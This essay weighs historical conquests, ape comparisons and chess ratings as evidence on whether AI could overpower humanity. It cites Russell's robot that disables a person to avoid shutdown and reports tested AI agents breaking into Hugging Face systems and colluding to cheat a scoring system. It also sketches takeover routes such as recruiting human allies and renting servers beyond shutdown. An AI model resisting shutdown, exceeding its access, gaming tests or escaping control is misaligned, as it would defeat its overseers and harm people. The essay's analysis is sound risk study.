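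This finding can support either side. If humans differ from chimpanzees only in how well they keep and extend knowledge, then a difference of degree had enormous results, and AI might also differ from us by degree. Vinding could answer that the result depended on crossing a threshold. A species that forgets techniques as fast as it invents them doesn't advance, but one that forgets slightly more slowly can keep advancing for millennia. Humans have already crossed that threshold, so an AI that accumulated knowledge only slightly faster than we do would be very capable but would not have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees.

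AI's advantage might not be slight, however. Several readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that AI systems already absorb far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, then ages and dies, whereas a trained AI can be copied in minutes with all its knowledge. The copies could also combine expertise from many fields without waiting years for results to spread between them.

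One of these readers doubts that such abilities are as superhuman as they appear, since the systems learned from what people had put on the internet. The same program, run in 1950, might have achieved very little. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could have built a civilisation from nothing, as humans did. But an AI would not need to, since it would start with most of what humanity has written down. Chimpanzees, by contrast, have lived beside human civilisation without being able to acquire its knowledge.

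A contest can be one-sided even when the two sides differ only in degree. When European powers conquered most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, both sides had language and cumulative technology, but the Europeans had more technology, including industrial weapons and medicines that let more of their soldiers survive.

### What a gap of 700 points means

Vinding uses chess to question another popular view, that a village idiot and Einstein sit close together on a scale of intelligence and future AI will sit far above them both. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A human beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible program would be rated about 3600. On these estimates, the best human is more than 2,500 points above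 a beginner and only about 700 below the best possible program. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Chess does suggest that the range of human ability is wide. But 700 points is a small gap only in comparison with that range. If D is the difference in ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

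E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the expected score E is about 1/57, or 1.7 percent. Vinding puts it at about 1.5 percent. In a hundred games, the best human player in history could expect three or four draws and no wins.

The estimate of 3600 also looks too low. By 2025 the chess program Stockfish was rated above that on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. These ratings don't translate exactly into human ones, but the true gap could well be larger than 700 points.

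The chess example understates humanity's chances, because chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI in a laboratory would start with very little. Carlsen would almost certainly beat any program in a slow game if he began with an extra queen. To predict who will win, we need to know both which side plays better and how large a handicap it has.

Chess is also a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One reader of the forum post objects that most real conflicts are different, and gives the example of two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins against a more intelligent opponent, who can see that swerving is now the only way to survive. This is a fair warning against assuming that the more intelligent side always wins, but it applies only where the weaker side can make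 a serious threat. Chimpanzees can't seriously threaten humanity, but human governments might be able to threaten an AI.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises the simpler objection that humans and chimpanzees are a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, yet they don't control what happens to leopards, which sometimes kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a region dominates the others. Neanderthals complicate the comparison further, since their brains were at least as large as ours, yet our ancestors outlasted them.

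The leopard example refutes the claim that greater intelligence always brings dominance. A defender of the comparison can reply that intelligence brings dominance only beyond some threshold, such as the ability to make better weapons or to accumulate knowledge, and that chimpanzees are below it. This is plausible, but humans are the only living species above that threshold, and there is no known case of a species above it encountering a far more intelligent one. The post's author thinks there might be another such divide between humans and AI, but has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident of it. One case can't justify that confidence, nor can it justify much confidence that no further divide exists.

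### The wish to dominate

Some critics object that being able to dominate does not imply wanting to. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. They say that humans have such a drive because they evolved as social primates, and that orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, show much less of it.

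Russell replies that an AI needs no such drive. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by disabling the person, then its best plan for getting the coffee includes doing so. LeCun answers that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that subgoals of this kind are much weaker than built-in drives.

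He has kept to this view. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed barriers. His explanation supports part of Russell's point, since it means that agents can do serious harm while pursuing an assigned task, without any wish for power.

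The gorillas' history also favours Russell here. They lost much of their forest to people who wanted farmland and timber and had no interest in ruling gorillas. The real disagreement between Russell and LeCun is whether engineers can build safeguards good enough to prevent something similar, and apes provide no evidence about that.

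## Whether the comparisons carry over to AI

The conquistadors and the apes are two of many possible comparisons, and Barnett's main complaint in 2024 was about how writers on AI risk choose among them. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk and had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered equally valid. He was not sure, but thought it plausible that she avoided the dog because it would have undermined her thesis.

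Some readers replied that everyone selects analogies, since nobody accepts all of them, and that what matters is whether the chosen one is relevant. Another pointed out that Barnett also hadn't spelled out the intuitions behind his own expectation that people will shape AI to fill human roles in society. The most useful suggestion was to compare each analogy with a plausible rival and explain which fits better. For example, people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, while a pet chimpanzee is a wild animal kept in a house. One can then investigate whether training an AI is more like breeding dogs or adopting a chimpanzee.

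Cotra's example is about what an AI would want, but Barnett's complaint applies equally to analogies about who would win. Someone who cites Cortés could instead have cited a conquistador who failed.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected to be accused of cherry-picking. He answered that three such successes from one small region in one generation can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no other Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also said that he had never heard of Albuquerque until the day he started writing. He had predicted from the other two cases that history would contain a third like them, and then he found Albuquerque. The successful prediction is some evidence for his argument, but he was looking for conquerors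 who won, so his search would not have found those who lost.

Quite a few expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated and absorbed in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had made his fortune as one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and some 200 horses. He spent three years wandering through what is now the southeastern United States before dying of fever. His expedition conquered nothing, and about half his men survived.

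In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their commander, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's groom and knew how Spanish cavalry fought. After another uprising in 1598, they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river, and they stayed largely independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the late nineteenth century. The Portuguese failed at Aden and also lost to Chinese fleets near Canton in 1521 and 1522.

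These failures don't refute Kokotajlo's counterexample, but they undermine his claim that there were few failures, and they provide some evidence about why conquests succeeded or failed. De Soto had Spanish weapons, horses and first-hand experience of the conquest of Peru, but he lacked an empire to take over, one with a ruler he could hold hostage and a population used to paying tribute to a capital. The Mapuche had no single ruler either. Ming China had one, but it also had cannons and a government willing to use them at once.

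Small forces seem to have done best against centralised states with enemies inside their borders. The world as a whole has no single ruler to capture, which is somewhat reassuring, but particular countries and companies may be easier targets.

### Other precedents

An essay from January 2026, written with extensive help from an AI, catalogues precedents for thirteen ways that superhuman AI could go wrong. Its section on takeover adds more cases to Kokotajlo's three, including the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, the Manchu conquest of China, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023, five days after the board dismissed him. The author looked for cases in which a pattern had already caused serious harm, so the length of the list doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. The list also includes people who eventually lost, such as Napoleon, who was defeated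 by a coalition of his enemies.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The modern army would clearly win, but it starts out equipped, while an AI would first have to invent its weapons and get them built. Kraus doubts that this would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans. The conquistadors are the more useful precedent for that early stage, because they won without a two-century lead.

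Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757 may be a better precedent still. The East India Company, a British firm, had traded in Bengal for more than a century when it quarrelled with the province's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had about 3,100 men, most of them Indian, and eight guns. Siraj ud-Daulah had about 50,000 men and more than fifty guns, many of them heavier. But Clive had joined a plot among the ruler's bankers and generals, and one of those generals, Mir Jafar, kept his troops out of the battle. Only a small part of the ruler's army fought, and fewer than thirty of Clive's men died.

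The East India Company made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal, took enormous payments from him and removed him three years later. In 1764 about 7,000 of its troops defeated the combined forces of his successor, a neighbouring ruler and the Mughal emperor, who had some 40,000 men. The following year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. No epidemic explains the Company's success, and unlike Albuquerque, it came to govern a large and rich territory on land. Its hosts had let it in because it was useful to them. But it also had the support of the British navy and could pay a standing army, and an AI would need some equivalent of these to stay in charge of its allies.

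Japan is the most encouraging case for the weaker side. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had no steam navy or modern artillery, and its government soon signed treaties that gave foreigners control over tariffs and exempted them from Japanese courts. After a civil war in 1868, a new government hired foreign engineers, sent officials abroad to study and built a conscript army. The foreigners lost their legal privileges in 1899, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

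One comment under Kokotajlo's post argues that Japan survived because it matched the Western powers in diplomatic skill, since the technological gap was probably no smaller than the one the Aztecs faced. That may be part of the reason, but Japan's leaders also knew what Britain had done to China in the Opium War, and the Western powers mostly wanted trade. Most importantly, Japan had about fifty years to catch up, using technology that its engineers could understand and copy. Humans facing a hostile AI might not have that much time, and might not be able to understand or copy its technology.

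These cases don't give a reliable base rate of success, because the result depends on which ones are counted. Three successes in Kokotajlo's post and the four failures above (Florida twice, Chile and China) would put the rate at 43 percent. Adding Plassey raises it to 50 percent, and counting Aden separately lowers it again. The cases are also not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés. Even a complete list of expeditions would not settle whether an AI is comparable to them.

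### From experience to intelligence

Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors' skill to experience rather than intelligence, and he only supposes that an AI's intelligence could take the place of experience. He adds that if he is wrong, and the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion becomes even stronger. This doesn't follow, because if skill didn't win those wars, something else did, such as luck or divisions among their opponents, and we would need a reason to expect an AI to benefit from it too.

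It is unclear how far intelligence can replace experience. An AI could read everything written about conquest and diplomacy, and it would know far more about humans than Cortés knew about the Aztecs. It could also practise on simulated opponents. But Cortés's generation learned some of what it knew by trying things on real people and seeing what they would tolerate. An AI that tried this could reveal its intentions, and people might not give it a second chance. Experience also did not reliably bring success, since de Soto had it and still failed.

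Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that intelligence is not what gives anyone power. They divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, becoming much better at planning doesn't give an AI a password, a budget or legal authority.

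In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that intelligence doesn't by itself make someone powerful. If intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He notes that physicists don't run the world, and that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody.

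Patel is right about where power comes from, but the conquests show that an outsider can take over authority that others built. Cortés gave orders through Moctezuma, and Atahualpa's army obeyed him while he was Pizarro's prisoner. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that powerful people hire physicists. Intelligence may be necessary for power but not sufficient, and an AI could also hire people.

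Whether AI could win people over is partly an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Cortés needed both skills. The reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. It also cites forecasting tests in which AI had passed the median member of the public and was on course to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The forecasting results count against the prediction but don't yet refute it. The debates are weaker evidence, because changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting a general to betray his ruler.

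### Differences that favour humans, and differences that favour AI

The largest difference from the historical cases is probably that humans build AI systems, choose what to train them on and can test them before release. The Aztecs had no such control over Cortés. Bostrom grants that this is an advantage for humans: "we get to build the stuff". How much it helps depends on how well people understand what they have built. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers and can't tell how it will behave by looking at them. Kraus replies that cheap, fast AI models could continuously monitor a more capable one for signs of malice.

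AI also runs on chips and electricity that people supply, so in principle people can switch it off. Cortés had a similar weakness after his retreat from Tenochtitlan, when the Tlaxcalans could have starved or killed his army. They fed it because they wanted its help against the Aztecs. A company or government might likewise keep a suspect AI running because it needs the AI's work, and switching it off becomes more disruptive as more of the economy relies on it. Humans have this advantage for now, but they could lose it gradually without anyone deciding to give it up.

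AI has an advantage in numbers, or could soon have one. The conquistadors were few and could not quickly become many, whereas one AI system can run as many copies as there is hardware for. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies that might be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run many copies. Using estimates by Cotra, he calculated that they could run several hundred million for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. This figure doesn't include any copies run on machines rented with money the first ones earn.

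Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the conquistadors. He thinks the outcome turns on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, which is close to the combined-strength model that Kokotajlo set out to refute. The two men give separate reasons for the same worry, so someone who rejects the historical analogy still has to answer Karnofsky. But his calculation assumes, without argument, that the AI copies would act together. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects to this assumption. The copies would also start out on computers that somebody else owned.

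Another difference is that AI already works inside the society it would have to overpower. Cortés needed interpreters and months of travel to find the Aztecs' enemies, while an AI can talk to people in their own languages from the start. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and that these allies could rent servers where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans and the advisers end up ruling. Barnett, by contrast, expects AIs to be so closely integrated with society that people will inspect them constantly and regulators will watch them more closely as their influence grows. On balance, working inside society makes it easier for AI to find allies, but also easier for humans to notice what it is doing.

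Finally, humans can study the precedents. Moctezuma couldn't learn from the fall of the Incas because the Aztecs fell first, and Atahualpa seems to have known little about the fall of Mexico. If Kokotajlo is right that the losers mainly lacked experience, each smaller incident of AI misbehavior gives humans some of the experience the Aztecs lacked. Kraus makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose fictional takeover happens in a world that has learned almost nothing from earlier AI. An AI can read the same history books, so humans' advantage comes less from the books than from what governments and companies do after an incident.

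### Would rival AIs unite?

Kokotajlo thinks it is a mistake to hope that humans could play AIs with different goals off against one another. Mexico's rulers failed to do this with the Spaniards. He points out that European states fought one another almost constantly, yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American prophet who tells his people that whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans will protect them too, if they register as a nation and sign treaties, and says the prophet "would have been disastrously wrong". Kokotajlo expects that AIs, even while competing furiously, would find a way to exclude humans from any deal they reached.

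The colonial record is more varied than this. Rivalry among stronger powers can protect a weaker one, though the protection may end when the rivalry does. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because neither Britain nor France wanted the other to have it, though it gave up territory to both. Ethiopia bought rifles from several European countries and defeated an Italian army with them in 1896. The Iroquois kept a good deal of freedom for decades by balancing the French against the British, and lost much of it after Britain drove France out of Canada.

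The colonial powers were also all outsiders to the people they divided, whereas some rival AIs might really work for humans and be part of humanity's defence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer any of them well enough to keep it on our side. Kraus thinks steering them might be easier than that, and that control need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The answer depends on how well AI training works, so history can't settle it.

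There is now some evidence that AI agents can organise themselves without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Their report for the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating and working together on shared projects. But the agents were all taking the same test and wanted to cheat the same scoring system, and most of the activity came from a single internal model, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. The agents had little to fight over, so their cooperation is poor evidence about what AIs with conflicting goals would do.
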